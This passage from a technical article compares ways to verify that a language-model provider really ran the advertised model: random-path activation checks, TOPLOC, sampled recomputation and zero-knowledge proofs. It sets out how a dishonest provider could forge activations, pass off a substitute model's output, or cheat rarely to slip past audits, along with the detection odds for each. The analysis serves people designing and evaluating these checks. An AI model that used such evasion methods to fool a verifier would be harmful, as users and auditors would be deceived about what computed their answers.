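A further experiment is closer to what a dishonest provider would want. The forger takes the specified model's true output, swaps the scores of the most and least likely tokens, and adjusts the model's internal activations to match the altered output. Every attempt left measurable differences, the smallest of which was 0.031. Whether a user would detect a difference that small depends on how much rounding error the check has to allow. A forger could also try to spread a larger error over many layers, so that each equation stayed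 within the allowed margin.

### How many equations a forger has to break

In the small example, the forger changed one of two neurons, and the path found it half the time. In a layer of $N$ neurons, a path finds a single changed neuron with probability $1/N$. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* states that no test that samples one path can guarantee a higher chance of detection against a forger who is free to choose the activations.

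Each layer of Llama-2-7B has at least 4,096 neurons, so one path would catch such a forgery at most 0.024% of the time. A provider that altered one neuron in every request would go undetected for about 4,000 requests on average. The user could sample more paths, but they would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of detection, and each path makes the proof larger. The researchers expect penalties to deter many providers even when the chance of detection is low. They leave full protection against arbitrary forgeries of language-model output as an open problem.

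The limit matters less for a provider that wants to do less arithmetic. To break only one equation, it has to satisfy all the others, so it must compute nearly every activation with the specified model's weights. If it skips work, it breaks many equations. Suppose it computed 99% of the neurons in each of 192 layers and made up the rest. If the path chose each neuron in a layer with equal probability, the user would catch the provider about 85% of the time, and the provider would save 1% of the arithmetic.

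The low detection rate is more useful to a provider that wants to save time. The provider could let a substitute model write the answer, run the specified model over the finished text in one parallel pass, and alter a few activations wherever the specified model would have chosen a different word. Gradient descent could find these alterations near the output, where the search would again pass through only a small part of the network. Changing more neurons makes the search easier but raises the chance of detection in proportion. Changing 40 of the 4,096 neurons in one layer would carry a detection risk of about 1% per path. The published attacks do not test this combination.

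The paper also proposes a version with two providers, at least one of which must be honest. If their outputs differ, they use binary search over their commitments to find the first step on which they disagree, and the user checks only that step. This removes the $1/N$ limit because the search leads to the false step, but the user has to pay two providers and trust that they aren't working together.

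### Recomputing or proving the whole computation

A checker that can run the specified model doesn't need a learned verifier. In TOPLOC, which Liu describes as a check that the advertised model produced the served tokens, the provider commits to a compressed code of its activations. The code is locality-sensitive, so similar activations give similar codes. A checker can recompute the activations from the prompt and answer and compare them with the code. *DiFR*'s comparison of public providers with a local copy, mentioned at the start, also requires access to the model.

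Direct vector optimisation is of little help when the target is the honest activations themselves. A forger can't calculate a vector's distance from them without knowing them, and the simplest way to obtain them is to run the specified model. The checker must still allow for rounding, so a copy of the model stored at slightly lower precision may be hard to distinguish from the original. The checker also has to confirm that the specified model would have chosen the served words, since the provider could have run that model over text written by a substitute model.

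The users SVIP was designed for can't do the recomputation because they can't run the specified model, but a platform or outside auditor could recompute a sample of requests. Rechecking one request in a hundred would add about 1% to the total arithmetic, and the checker can process each finished answer in a single parallel pass. But a provider that cheated rarely could go unnoticed for a long time. If it used a substitute model for one request in ten, an auditor checking one in a hundred would examine a dishonest answer about once in every thousand requests.

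A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the values inside it. Sun, Li and colleagues report that zkLLM took 803 seconds to produce a proof for one Llama-2-13B prompt. In experiments reported in the random-path test paper, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B on an RTX 3090, and checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. The paper's own protocol took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations and 12.4 milliseconds to check a path, but its proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

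Even a perfect proof can establish only that weights with a certain commitment turned a certain input into a certain output. The user must separately confirm that the commitment belongs to the specified model, because a provider could commit to Llama-2-7B, call it Llama-3.1-70B, and prove every computation correctly. For an open model, anyone with the weights can calculate the commitment and publish it. The user also has to check that the proved input is their own prompt, with no hidden instructions added, and that the proof covers the choice of each word as well as the scores used to choose it.

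The table compares the checks. The costs come from different models and machines, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Check | What it fixes | What a forger may still choose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVIP without a secret | The label for the prompt | Any vector that gives the label, and the answer | Returned vector of about 4 KB |
| SVIP with a secret | A label the provider shouldn't be able to compute | Any vector, but without knowing the target; the answer | Under 0.002 seconds for the provider and 0.006 for the user |
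| Liu's feature commitment | The features, before the user picks positions | The features themselves, and which model writes the answer | 2.1% more time in batches of 32 |
| Random-path test | The weights, the input, and all activations before the user picks a path | Which equations to break, with at least a $1/N$ chance of detection per path if one breaks in a fully connected layer | 5.8 milliseconds to commit and a 3.4 MB proof for Llama-2-7B |
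| Recomputation | Activations close to those of a trusted copy | Small differences within the rounding margin; the words, unless the checker tests them too | A run of the specified model for each request checked |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The whole computation under the committed weights | Anything outside the proved statement, such as the model's name | 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B and 803 for Llama-2-13B with zkLLM |
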